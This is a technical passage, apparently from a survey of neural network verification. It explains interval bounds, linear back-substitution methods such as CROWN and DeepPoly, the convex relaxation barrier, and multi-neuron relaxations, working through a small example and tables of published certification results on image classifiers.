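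The paper measures the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The radius is 2/255, so each colour value may change by up to 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. A network trained against attacks classified 81.2 percent of the unaltered test images correctly, but its exact ranges were only about 0.1 percent as wide as its interval ranges. With interval training, the exact ranges were 80 percent as wide as the interval ranges, but accuracy fell to 63.0 percent.

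Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds tends to work less well. De Palma and colleagues attribute this to the loss becoming harder to minimise as the bounds get tighter. The best current methods therefore keep interval bounds but rely on them less. SABR computes them only on a small box around a point an attack found. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss at the attacked point and the interval loss over the full box.

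Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) retuned and compared these methods in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. For each method, the table gives the setting with the highest certified accuracy among those they list. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and that a verifier proves robust. Tiny ImageNet is a harder set of photographs with 200 classes.

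| Test set and radius | Training method | Accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | intervals only | 69.2 | 56.0 |
| | SABR | 80.2 | 64.4 |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.9 | 64.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | intervals only | 51.0 | 35.4 |
| | SABR | 54.9 | 35.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.2 | 35.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | intervals only | 32.1 | 21.6 |
| | SABR | 40.6 | 28.9 |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.8 | 30.7 |

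By comparison, Hwang and colleagues put the accuracy of the best ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 at over 99 percent. At the larger radius of 8/255, the newer methods prove no more images robust than plain interval training does. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at this radius has been marginal since interval training was introduced.

Even these figures somewhat overstate how well intervals perform. The certified accuracies come from a complete verifier given up to 1,000 seconds per image, so they don't show how many images interval bounds alone would prove robust. The researchers also tuned the methods on the test images, as is common in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments with separate tuning images, the results were always worse.

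Retraining isn't always possible, either. Liao and colleagues point out that whoever verifies a network may not have access to its training data. They tested a digit classifier with only 500 ReLUs and ordinary accuracy of 99 percent. After attacks, it could still have been robust on as many as 90 percent of the images, but α,β-CROWN could prove this for only 40 percent, even with 2,000 seconds per image. Verifying a photograph classifier with more than 100,000 ReLUs, trained to be easy to verify, took about two seconds per image and left no case undecided, but that classifier's accuracy was 29 percent.

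## How far do linear bounds carried back to the inputs get?

Back-substitution keeps part of the dependence between neurons that is lost with intervals. In the running example, it recovers half of what intervals lose, raising the lower bound from −1.5 to −0.5. The bound is still negative, so the answer is still "unknown".

### The triangle around one ReLU

A linear layer needs no approximation, since its outputs are already linear expressions in its inputs. A ReLU needs none either if its pre-activation z keeps the same sign on the box, because its output is then z everywhere or 0 everywhere. Only the unstable neurons, those whose lower and upper bounds l and u on z satisfy l < 0 < u, need an approximation.

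On [l, u], the graph of an unstable ReLU consists of two straight segments. One runs flat from (l, 0) to (0, 0), and the other rises from there to (u, u). Any convex region that contains the graph must also contain the triangle with these three points as corners. Since the two segments are sides of the triangle, the triangle itself contains the graph, so it is the smallest convex region that does. Three inequalities describe it:

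y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The upper line joins the endpoints of the ReLU's graph at z = l and z = u. Its error is largest at z = 0, where the line's height is −ul/(u − l) and the ReLU's output is 0. The first ReLU of the running example has l = −2 and u = 2, so its upper line is y1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 and the largest error is 1. This error shrinks as either bound approaches 0. With l = −0.1 and u = 2, it would be less than 0.1.

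The triangle has one upper line but two lower ones, and fast methods keep only one lower line per neuron. Singh and colleagues explain why. Suppose a later neuron adds up the outputs of p unstable ReLUs. If each output has two lower lines, there are 2^p ways to pick one for each, and every choice gives a different lower bound on the sum. To avoid this growth, the methods use a single line

y ≥ a·z, with a somewhere in [0, 1].

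The line a·z is a valid lower bound on ReLU(z) for every slope a from 0 to 1, because a·z is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. The slopes a = 0 and a = 1 give the two lower sides of the triangle.

### Back-substitution

We want a lower bound on a linear expression in the outputs of some layer of ReLUs. Back-substitution works as follows.

1. Replace each ReLU output y by a linear expression in its pre-activation z. Use z if the neuron is always active and 0 if it is always inactive. If it is unstable, use the lower line a·z when y has a positive coefficient, and the upper line when y has a negative one.
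2. Replace each z by its formula in the previous layer's outputs, and collect the terms.
3. Repeat both steps for each earlier layer until only the inputs remain.
4. Minimise over the box by setting each input with a positive coefficient to its lowest value and each input with a negative coefficient to its highest.

The sign matters in step 1 because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. For example, a lower bound on −3y requires an upper bound on y. The final number is a sound lower bound because none of the replacements raises the value of the expression anywhere in the box.

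Collecting terms in step 2 is what gives the method its advantage over intervals. In the network from Singh and colleagues, one neuron in the second hidden layer adds two ReLU outputs, each at most 2, so intervals give an upper bound of 4. The pre-activations of these two ReLUs are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, and each has the upper line 0.5·z + 1. The sum is therefore at most

0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2 = x1 + 2,

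which is at most 3. The x2 terms have cancelled. (The true maximum is 2.)

The upper lines require l and u for every unstable neuron. To get them, the method runs back-substitution on each pre-activation separately, once for each bound, starting from the first hidden layer, and this takes most of the running time. In a network with L layers of at most n neurons, bounding one neuron takes on the order of n²L operations. There are up to nL neurons, so the total is on the order of n³L². *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) gives the same figure for its method, CROWN. Interval bounds need only about n²L operations for the whole network, so with ten layers of 1,000 neurons, back-substitution does roughly 10,000 times as much arithmetic. Even so, in 2018 CROWN took about a minute on a single processor core for a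 network with more than 10,000 neurons.

### The bound on the running example

The second ReLU is always active, so y2 = z2. The first is unstable and has coefficient −1 in the margin, so we use its upper line:

m = y2 − y1 ≥ z2 − (0.5·z1 + 1)

= (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 1

= 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5.

Both coefficients are positive, so the minimum is at (−1, −1), where the expression equals −0.5 − 1.5 + 1.5 = −0.5. Yang and colleagues report the same value.

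The true margin is lowest at the corners (−1, −1) and (1, −1), where it is 0.5. At (−1, −1) the pre-activation z1 is 0, so the ReLU outputs 0, but the upper line allows y1 = 1. The linear bound there is therefore −0.5, one unit below the true margin, and it fails to prove robustness. The error is the same along the whole diagonal x1 = x2. It falls to zero at (1, −1), where z1 = 2 and the upper line meets the ReLU.

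For a box of radius r, with r at most 1.25 so that the second ReLU stays active, z1 ranges over [−2r, 2r] and the upper line becomes y1 ≤ 0.5·z1 + r. Then

m ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 2.5 − r ≥ 2.5 − 3r.

This proves the property for every radius below 2.5/3, or about 0.833. Intervals stop at 0.625, and the property is true up to 1.25.

With only one input, linear bounds can do much better than this. Take the network f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) from the three-point data set of Mirman and colleagues. On [−ε, ε], its two ReLUs have the upper lines 0.5·x + 0.5·ε and −0.5·x + 0.5·ε. These add up to ε, so the lower bound on f is 1 − ε, its true minimum. On boxes of radius below 1 around the other two data points, both ReLUs are stable, so the bounds are also exact. Back-substitution therefore proves this network robust at every radius below 1. Mirman and colleagues showed that intervals cannot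 do this for any ReLU network. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* proves more generally that every convex or concave piecewise linear function of one input can be computed by a ReLU network whose linear bounds are exact on every interval.

The running example has two inputs, and its margin on the box can be written as

m = 2.5 + x2 + min(x1, x2).

The paper's negative result for the maximum of two numbers also applies to the minimum, with the signs reversed. So the difficulty here is not due only to an unlucky choice of weights.

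### Methods that differ in their lower line

Several research groups developed back-substitution at about the same time under different names. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, sort these methods by the lines each uses to bound an unstable ReLU. All the line-based methods in the table below use the upper line of the triangle.

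Fast-Lin, DeepZ and Neurify give the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). The region between the lines is then a parallelogram, the simplest case of a zonotope (a flat-sided shape that is symmetric about its centre). *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), which introduced Fast-Lin, notes that Wong and Kolter had reached the same procedure by a different route, through the dual of a linear program.

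DeepPoly, by Singh and colleagues, and CROWN, by Zhang and colleagues, both give the lower line a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. The slope is 1 if u is greater than −l and 0 if u is smaller. The two methods are mathematically identical except in a tie, when u equals −l. DeepPoly then uses 0 and CROWN uses 1. The first ReLU of the running example is a tie.

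| Method | Upper bound on y | Lower bound on y | Area if l = −1, u = 3 | Bound on m in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | u | 0 | 12 | −1.5 |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ, Neurify | upper line | line parallel to the upper line | 3 | −0.5 |
| DeepPoly, CROWN | upper line | 0 or z, by area | 2 | −0.5 |
| α-CROWN | upper line | a·z, with a optimised | 2 to 6 | −0.5 |
| Linear program | upper line | both 0 and z | 1.5 | −0.5 |

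The choice of lower line affects how large a radius can be certified on larger networks. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on a CIFAR-10 classifier with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, using 100 test images with a random wrong label for each. CROWN certified an average radius of 0.00169, 26 percent larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00134, but took 17 seconds per image instead of 9. On a four-layer digit classifier, the gain in radius was 21 percent.

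A smaller area doesn't guarantee a better bound, though. With l = −1 and u = 3, the area rule gives the line y ≥ z. The lower bound on y alone is then −1, even though a ReLU never outputs a negative number and intervals give 0. A verifier can compute both bounds and keep the higher one.

### Optimising the slope

We can search for the best slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) do this with gradient steps, and their method is now known as α-CROWN. It starts from slopes set by a quick rule and computes the bound by back-substitution. It then calculates how the bound changes with each slope, moves every slope a little in the direction that raises the bound, and resets any slope that has left [0, 1] to the nearer end. Every slope in that range gives a sound bound, so stopping the search early may leave the bound looser, but it will still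 be sound. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes DeepPoly as the special case with no optimisation steps, and states that T steps require T full backward passes through the network.

In the running example there is nothing to optimise. The only unstable neuron has a negative coefficient in the margin, so back-substitution uses its upper line, and the slope a never appears in the calculation. It would appear in an upper bound on m:

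m ≤ z2 − a·z1 = (1 − a)·x1 + (1 + a)·x2 + 2.5.

But even here the choice of a has no effect. For every a in [0, 1], the two coefficients are nonnegative and add up to 2, so the maximum over the box is 4.5.

The slope matters when an unstable neuron has a positive coefficient and other terms pull against it. Consider a network with one input x in [−1, 1] and the output

f(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5·max(0, x + 1) + 0.75.

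The second ReLU is always active, so f(x) = max(0, x) − 0.5·x + 0.25, which is never below 0.25. Replacing the remaining ReLU by a·x gives (a − 0.5)·x + 0.25, with a minimum of 0.25 − |a − 0.5|. With a = 0 or a = 1, the only slopes DeepPoly and CROWN consider, the bound is −0.25 and the proof fails. With a = 0.5 it is 0.25, the exact minimum. (Fast-Lin's older rule also picks 0.5 here, and so beats its successors on this network.)

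In deeper networks such cases are common, because the method needs both an upper and a lower bound on every hidden pre-activation, and a neuron with a negative coefficient in one bound has a positive coefficient in the other. Better slopes in early layers also narrow the ranges of later neurons, which makes their triangles smaller. If the running example had another ReLU with pre-activation y2 − y1, its upper line would be off by as much as 1.125 using the interval range [−1.5, 4.5]. Back-substitution narrows the range to [−0.5, 4.5] and reduces the largest error to 0.45.

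### Using the whole triangle

The other standard improvement is to keep both lower lines and give up back-substitution. The inputs, pre-activations and outputs become variables in a linear program, which minimises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. A general-purpose solver then finds the exact minimum over all points that satisfy every neuron's triangle inequalities.

For the running example, the linear program again returns −0.5. Back-substitution used only inequalities in the program, so the program's minimum can't be lower than −0.5. The program attains this value at x1 = x2 = −1 with y1 = 1, where the margin is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. This point satisfies every inequality, since y1 is at least 0, at least z1 = 0, and at most 0.5·0 + 1 = 1.

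A different upper line wouldn't help either. Any line in z1 that lies on or above the ReLU must be at least 0 at z1 = −2 and at least 2 at z1 = 2. At the midpoint, z1 = 0, the line is therefore at least the average of these values, which is 1. So with any such line, the bound at the corner (−1, −1) is at most −0.5.

Linear programming does help where back-substitution has picked a poor lower line. In the network f above, the inequalities y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x together give 0.25 without a search for a slope. Salman and colleagues show that back-substitution with the best possible slopes gives exactly the same bound as the linear program if both methods start from the same ranges for the hidden neurons. Optimising slopes is therefore another way to solve that program, and according to Xu and colleagues it can be ten to a hundred times faster because it runs on graphics processors.

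Slope optimisation can even give a tighter bound than a linear program, despite the equivalence, because the two can use different ranges. A linear program needs fixed values of l and u for every neuron, since treating them as variables would make the problem non-linear. Slope optimisation recomputes the ranges as the slopes change. In one experiment by Xu and colleagues, a linear program built on ranges from unoptimised slopes gave a much tighter bound at first, but slope optimisation quickly produced a tighter one. When they rebuilt the program with the improved ranges, its bound was slightly tighter than that of slope optimisation.

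In practice, verifiers exploit this only in part. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) explains that existing implementations compute the hidden neurons' ranges once at the start, for instance with α-CROWN, and then optimise only the final bound. Hidden neurons usually outnumber the outputs by several orders of magnitude, so repeatedly updating all their ranges takes more time than the tighter triangles save.

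### A limit shared by a whole family of methods

By 2019 there were many such methods, some working directly with the relaxed network and others with its dual. Salman and colleagues asked how much any of them could still improve. They considered every method that replaces the activation functions with convex constraints one layer at a time, given a separate range for each pre-activation. For ReLUs, the tightest such constraints are the triangles, so none of these methods can prove a tighter bound than the linear program over all the triangles. Salman and colleagues call this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

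A dual method looks at first as though it might escape. It leaves the ReLUs exactly as they are and relaxes the equations that connect the layers, by charging a price for violating them. In the running example, let z1 take any value in [−2, 2], and charge a price μ for the difference between z1 and x1 − x2. We then minimise

x1 + x2 + 2.5 − max(0, z1) + μ·(z1 − x1 + x2)

over the box and over z1. In the real network the last term is always zero, so for every price μ the minimum is a sound lower bound on m, and we are free to choose the price that gives the highest one.

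For μ between 0 and 1, the terms with x1 and x2 contribute (1 − μ)·x1 + (1 + μ)·x2, which is at least −2. The terms with z1 contribute μ·z1 − max(0, z1), which is smallest at one end of the range, where it equals −2μ or 2μ − 2. The best compromise is μ = 0.5, which makes both of these −1. The bound is then

−2 + 2.5 − 1 = −0.5,

and prices outside [0, 1] only make it worse. The best price equals the slope of the triangle's upper line. Salman and colleagues prove that this is no coincidence. For ReLUs and most other common activation functions, the best dual bound on the original network equals the best bound from the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation.

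The theorem doesn't establish how low the limit is on real networks. To find out, they solved the linear programs exactly, including two for the range of each hidden neuron, on a cluster of 1,000 machines. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time. The table gives some of their results for digit classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each. Robust error is the percentage of test images for which the network gives a wrong answer somewhere in the box. An attack gives a lower bound on this percentage, and a relaxation gives an upper bound. The exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, run for up to an hour per problem, gives both.

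| Training and radius | Attack: at least (%) | Exact solver (%) | All triangles: at most (%) | Fast back-substitution: at most (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.02 | 10.06 | 10.16 to 13.48 | 26.41 | 35.11 |
| Against attacks, 0.1 | 15.86 | 16.25 to 34.37 | 61.59 | 71.34 |
| For provable bounds, 0.1 | 13.39 | 14.45 | 17.24 | 18.32 |

In the first row, the full linear program proves robustness for noticeably more images than fast back-substitution does. But it still fails on at least 12.9 percent of the test images even though the network is robust on them, since the true robust error is at most 13.48 percent. The attack's error estimate is within about 3.4 percentage points of the true robust error, so most of the gap between attack and proof on this network comes from the relaxation. In the last row, where training has already adapted the network to this kind of bound, the gap largely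 closes.

Salman and colleagues also compared the smallest radius at which an attack succeeded with the largest radius they could certify. The first was 1.5 to 5 times the second for ordinary and attack-trained digit classifiers, and 1.5 to 2 times on CIFAR-10. They used only ten images per data set because the programs took so much computation to solve, and the attack may account for part of each gap. In the running example, where we know the true radius, its ratio to the certified radius is 1.25/0.833 = 1.5.

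### What has passed the limit since

α-CROWN came after these experiments but stays below the limit. It beats linear programs whose ranges come from cheaper methods, whereas Salman and colleagues gave every neuron the tightest range that the triangles allow. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) accordingly lists α-CROWN among the incomplete methods, along with intervals and CROWN.

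A method can get past the limit only by dropping one of the assumptions behind it. One is that the relaxation uses only a separate range for each pre-activation. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting error geometric loss and distinguishes it from functional loss, which comes from choosing poor lines for given ranges. It shows that α-CROWN has no functional loss.

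The running example fits this description. The separate ranges of z1 and z2 describe a square of area 16. Over this square, the linear bound z2 − 0.5·z1 − 1 and the true difference y2 − y1 both have a minimum of −1.5, so better lines could not raise the bound's minimum. But the pairs (z1, z2) that the inputs can produce fill only a tilted square of area 8. All the remaining error comes from requiring the bound to hold for pairs such as (2, 0.5), which no input produces.

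Chiu and colleagues reduce geometric loss by tracking how each layer's linear map stretches and tilts the set of possible values. Their inputs lie within a fixed Euclidean distance of a given point. Bounding each coordinate separately is especially loose for such a set, because in n dimensions the corners of the box around a ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. On five image classifiers, their method improved verified accuracy over the best earlier methods by 17% to 57.5%.

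Other methods relax several ReLUs jointly, which takes a lot of computation. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) saves time by doing this only for a few neurons where single-neuron bounds work badly. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* that even the tightest convex relaxation of each whole layer can't give exact bounds for every ReLU network.

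The verifiers that win competitions mostly get past the limit by splitting the problem into cases, so that unstable neurons become stable, and computing new linear bounds for each case. Ladner and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as combining linear bound propagation with branch and bound. It also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible points from the relaxation. It first runs α-CROWN on the whole box and splits only if the result is too loose, as it would be for the running example, where the bound is −0.5.

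## Can a tighter relaxation prove the property without splitting into cases?

A tighter relaxation can prove the property without splitting in the running example. The triangle relaxation gives a lower bound of −0.5 on the margin because it allows y1 = 1 at the corner (−1, −1), where the real network has y1 = 0. A relaxation that uses the inputs x1 and x2, instead of only the pre-activation z1, removes this error and raises the bound to 0.5, which is the exact minimum.

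### Relaxing the ReLU together with its linear map

The triangle describes y1 in terms of z1 alone. Every point on the diagonal x1 = x2 has z1 = 0, so the triangle allows the same outputs at all of them. It has to allow y1 = 1 at the centre of the box, because the centre is halfway between the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where y1 is 2 and 0, and a convex region that contains two points also contains their midpoint. But the corner (−1, −1) doesn't lie between any other points of the box, so a convex region doesn't have to allow y1 = 1 there.

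Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020) use this in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. They treat the linear map and the ReLU as a single function y = max(0, w·x + b) and look for the smallest convex region that contains its graph over the box of inputs x. For the first ReLU of the running example, this region lies in the three-dimensional space of (x1, x2, y1) instead of the plane of (z1, y1).

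Their Theorem 1 describes the region exactly. For each input x_i, let s_i be the end of its interval where the term w_i·x_i is smallest, and e_i the end where it is largest. For any set A of inputs, let z(A) be the pre-activation when the inputs in A are at s_i and all the others are at e_i. If the pre-activation is nonnegative with every input at s_i, or negative with every input at e_i, the neuron is stable and needs no relaxation. Otherwise the smallest convex region consists of all points with x in the box, y ≥ 0, y ≥ w·x + b and

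y ≤ (sum of w_i·(x_i − s_i) over i in A) + z(A)·(x_h − s_h)/(e_h − s_h)

for every set A and every further input h such that z(A) ≥ 0 but adding h to A makes it negative. (Inputs with weight zero play no part.)

We can understand the formula by starting with every input at s_i and moving the inputs to e_i one at a time. At first the pre-activation is negative and the output stays at 0, so the inputs we move during this stage get a coefficient of zero. Moving some input h then makes the pre-activation nonnegative, and the output becomes z(A), where A contains the inputs we haven't moved yet. From then on the ReLU is active, so each input in A gets its full weight. The right-hand side is the linear function that agrees with the neuron at every corner we pass. Moving the inputs in a different order can give a different inequality.

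In the running example z1 = x1 − x2 is smallest at (−1, 1), where it is −2. Moving either input to its other end raises z1 to 0, and moving the remaining one raises it to 2. If we move x2 first, then h = 2, A = {1} and z(A) = 0, and the inequality is

y1 ≤ 1 + x1.

If we move x1 first, we get

y1 ≤ 1 − x2.

Both are easy to check. For example, 1 + x1 is at least 0 because x1 ≥ −1, and at least x1 − x2 because x2 ≥ −1, so it is at least max(0, x1 − x2).

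The average of the two right-hand sides is 1 + 0.5·(x1 − x2), which is the upper line of the triangle. So the triangle keeps only the average of two stronger inequalities, and this average is too weak for the proof. With y1 ≤ 1 + x1 we get

m ≥ (x1 + x2 + 2.5) − (1 + x1) = x2 + 1.5 ≥ 0.5,

and the property is proved. The x1 terms cancel, just as they did when we worked out the true minimum by cases. With only y1 ≤ 1 − x2, the bound is x1 + 2·x2 + 1.5, whose minimum is −1.5, no better than intervals.

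The bound is exact because the margin on the box equals x1 + x2 + 2.5 − y1, which is linear in x1, x2 and y1. A linear expression has the same minimum over a set as over the smallest convex region around it, since averaging points can't produce a value below the lowest one. The same argument works for any network with one hidden layer and one unstable ReLU. For a box of radius r, the useful inequality becomes y1 ≤ r + x1, which gives m ≥ 2.5 − 2r. This proves the property for every radius below 1.25, the true limit, while the triangle relaxation proves it only up to about 0.833.

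With more inputs, the improvement can be much larger. Suppose a neuron sums an even number n of inputs, each in [−1, 1]. At a corner where half the inputs are 1 and half are −1, the pre-activation and output are both 0, but the triangle allows an output of n/2. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that in general the difference can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

### Finding the useful inequality

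The running example has only two of these inequalities, but a neuron with d inputs of nonzero weight can have as many as

⌈d/2⌉ · C(d, ⌈d/2⌉),

where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from d. This is 2 for d = 2, 1,260 for d = 10, and about 5·10³⁰ for d = 100. Each inequality corresponds to an edge of the box along which the pre-activation changes from negative to nonnegative, and the number of edges grows exponentially with d. Some neurons have only d inequalities, but a verifier can't count on that.

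A verifier never has to list all the inequalities. At a relaxed solution, meaning a point that satisfies the inequalities so far, it needs only the inequality that gives the lowest upper bound on y. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues find it as follows.

1. For each input, compute (x_i − s_i)/(e_i − s_i), the fraction of the way it has moved from s_i to e_i.
2. Sort the inputs by this fraction, lowest first.
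3. Add them to A in this order for as long as z(A) stays nonnegative. The input that would make it negative is h.

Back-substitution with the triangle reaches its minimum at (−1, −1), with y1 = 1. At this corner, x1 has fraction 0 and x2 has fraction 1. Adding x1 to A gives z(A) = 0, which is allowed, but adding x2 as well would give −2, so h = 2. The procedure therefore picks y1 ≤ 1 + x1, which requires y1 ≤ 0 at this corner and so rules out the relaxed solution. The other inequality, y1 ≤ 1 − x2, would have allowed y1 up to 2 there.

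A cutting plane is an inequality that removes a relaxed solution without removing any real behaviour of the network. Finding one by sorting takes on the order of n·log n steps for n inputs, and a more careful method takes on the order of n.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this procedure. OptC2V solves the linear program with the triangles, then does three rounds for each bound of adding the most violated inequality for each neuron and solving again. FastC2V uses back-substitution, which keeps only one upper line per neuron. After the first pass, it computes every neuron's value at the relaxed solution, replaces the upper line wherever it finds a violated inequality, and runs back-substitution again. One round is enough in the running example, raising the bound from −0.5 to 0.5. In larger networks, a replacement can make the bound worse, so FastC2V keeps the better of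 the two results.

### How much this helped in 2020

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both methods on the first 1,000 MNIST test images of handwritten digits, leaving out any the network misclassified. The table shows how many images each method proved robust for three networks. The 6x100 network has six layers of 100 neurons and the 9x200 network has nine layers of 200, both trained in the ordinary way. ConvBig is a convolutional network trained to be easier to verify. The input boxes have radii of 0.026, 0.015 and 0.3, respectively.

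| Method | 6x100 | Seconds per image on 6x100 | 9x200 | ConvBig |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 | 0.7 | 259 | 652 |
| FastC2V | 279 | 8.7 | 392 | 691 |
| Linear program with triangles | 201 | 50.5 | 307 | 743 |
| OptC2V | 429 | 136.7 | 528 | 771 |
| kPoly | 441 | 307 (on another machine) | 506 | 736 |
| No counterexample found by an attack | 842 | | 911 | 831 |

On the 6x100 network, FastC2V proved more images robust than the linear program did, in about a sixth of the time. So one well-chosen upper line per neuron can give better results than the whole triangle, and the method gets past the convex relaxation barrier without a linear program. On ConvBig, the linear program did better.

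Even so, the best method left 401 of the 842 images undecided on the smallest network. Some of these may have counterexamples that the attack missed, since it took only 20 steps from each of 100 random starting points.

One reason for the remaining gap is that the theorem assumes each neuron's inputs form a box, which is true in the first layer but generally not in later ones. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* that the resulting relaxation can even be looser than the triangle if a verifier drops the separately computed range of the pre-activation.

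For example, the extra ReLU with pre-activation y2 − y1 is always active, but it looks unstable if we use only the separate ranges of y1 and y2. The inequalities from Theorem 1 would then allow an output of 1.25 at the input (1, −1), where the true output is 0.5. De Palma and colleagues therefore keep both kinds of constraint. Their solvers work on the dual problem and run on graphics processors. These solvers reach better bounds than a general-purpose solver in about a tenth of the time.

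### Relaxing several neurons at once

The joint-input relaxation still handles each ReLU separately. Mao and colleagues give a tiny network for which this isn't enough:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x), with x in [−1, 1].

The two ReLUs are identical, so f is always 0. But at x = 0 the triangle relaxation allows each one to output anything from 0 to 0.5 independently, so the bounds on f are −0.5 and 0.5. The joint-input relaxation doesn't help, because with a single input it is the same as the triangle. Relaxing the two ReLUs together gives bounds of exactly 0, because their outputs are equal at every point the network can reach, and therefore also throughout the smallest convex region containing those points.

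The verifier kPoly, from Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, in *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*, relaxes groups of k unstable ReLUs in the same layer. Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1] and the ReLUs

p = max(0, x1 + x2)

q = max(0, x1 − x2),

and the task is to prove that p + 2q ≤ 4. The triangles give p ≤ 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 1 and q ≤ 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1, and so

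p + 2q ≤ 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 3,

which can be as large as 5.

As in the running example, the possible pairs of pre-activations form a tilted square inside the square that their separate ranges describe. kPoly cuts the tilted square into four pieces according to which ReLUs are active. Both ReLUs are linear on each piece, so we can describe the outputs there exactly. The smallest convex region around all four pieces satisfies a new inequality,

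2p + 2q − (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) ≤ 2.

We can check it by hand. Since 2·max(0, z) − z = |z|, the left-hand side is |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|, which is twice the larger of |x1| and |x2| and so at most 2. The inequality simplifies to p + q ≤ 1 + x1 ≤ 2. Adding q ≤ 2 gives p + 2q ≤ 4, which is the property. (The joint-input relaxation proves it too: p ≤ 1 + x2 and q ≤ 1 − x2 give p + 2q ≤ 3 − x2 ≤ 4.)

kPoly splits into cases, but only within a small group of neurons, and it merges the cases before moving on. A group of k ReLUs has 2^k pieces, and computing the convex region around them can take time exponential in k, which limits the size of the groups. Singh and colleagues compute this region directly only for k = 2 and k = 3, and build constraints for larger groups from those for smaller ones.

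They measured the effect on the 9x200 network by computing the volume of the box that encloses its outputs. The volume was about 4.5·10¹⁴ with single ReLUs, 5.1·10⁷ with pairs and 3.0·10⁵ with triples. The box has ten dimensions, one for each digit, so on average each side was about five times shorter with pairs and eight times shorter with triples than with single ReLUs. On the first 100 images for a small convolutional network, larger groups raised the number of proofs from 20 to 35. Random groups still gave 34, so the choice of which neurons to group hardly mattered.

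The kPoly results in the table also depend partly on an exact method. For the 6x100 and 9x200 networks, Singh and colleagues encoded the second layer of ReLUs as a mixed-integer program, which uses a 0-or-1 variable to record whether a ReLU is active. Solvers for such programs split into cases themselves.

kPoly's relaxation doesn't improve the bound of −0.5 in the running example. Only the first ReLU is unstable, so there is no other neuron to group it with, and Mao and colleagues note that the method then reduces to the triangle relaxation. They therefore study a stronger version that can also include the layer's stable neurons. This version would give 0.5 here, because it takes into account that z1 and z2 depend on the same inputs.

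*Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* relaxes two or three neurons from one layer together, choosing them by adapting rules that verifiers already use to decide which neuron to split on. The method fixes the coefficients of a few inequalities over the chosen neurons, then computes how tight each inequality can be. It bounds the expression in each inequality separately for every combination of active and inactive neurons and keeps the weakest bound, so that the inequality holds in every case. In the paper's example, relaxing two ReLUs together raises the lower bound on the output from −0.15 to 0.1.

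The paper tests the method inside an existing verifier, Marabou, with a limit of just under four hours per query.

| First bounding step in Marabou | Queries solved, out of 344 | Average seconds per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 202 | 751 |
| Two or three selected neurons | 301 | 619 |
| Groups from nearly all unstable neurons | 94 | 4,622 |

On one set of 36 queries, relaxing nearly all the neurons solved every query, while the selective method solved 29. The tighter bounds help when there is time to compute them, but there usually wasn't enough. The evidence is fairly narrow because 144 of the 344 queries concern a single image, at four radii and on four networks. Marabou also split into cases after this first step, using DeepPoly for the later bounds, so the results don't show how many properties the relaxation proves by itself.

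A verifier can also derive cutting planes over several neurons from cases it has already proved. For example, if it has shown that no counterexample has two particular ReLUs both active, it can add the inequality a + b ≤ 1 to its remaining cases, where a and b are 1 when the corresponding ReLU is active and 0 when it is inactive. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* derives its inequalities this way and solves benchmarks that were too large for earlier cutting-plane methods.

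### Why larger groups are not always enough

Suppose we had unlimited computation and could relax all the neurons of a layer together. The bounds for a network with one hidden layer would then always be exact because, as in the running example, the output is linear in the hidden neurons.

With a second hidden layer this argument fails, because the rest of the network is no longer linear. One of the constructions in Mao and colleagues' proof needs only a single input x in [−1, 1]. The first hidden layer computes

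u1 = max(0, x + 1)

u2 = max(0, x),

and the rest of the network computes

f = 2·|u1 − 1| + 2·|u2 − 0.5|,

using two ReLUs for each absolute value. As x goes from −1 to 1, the pair (u1, u2) moves in a straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then in another straight line to (2, 1). On this bent path f is never below 1.

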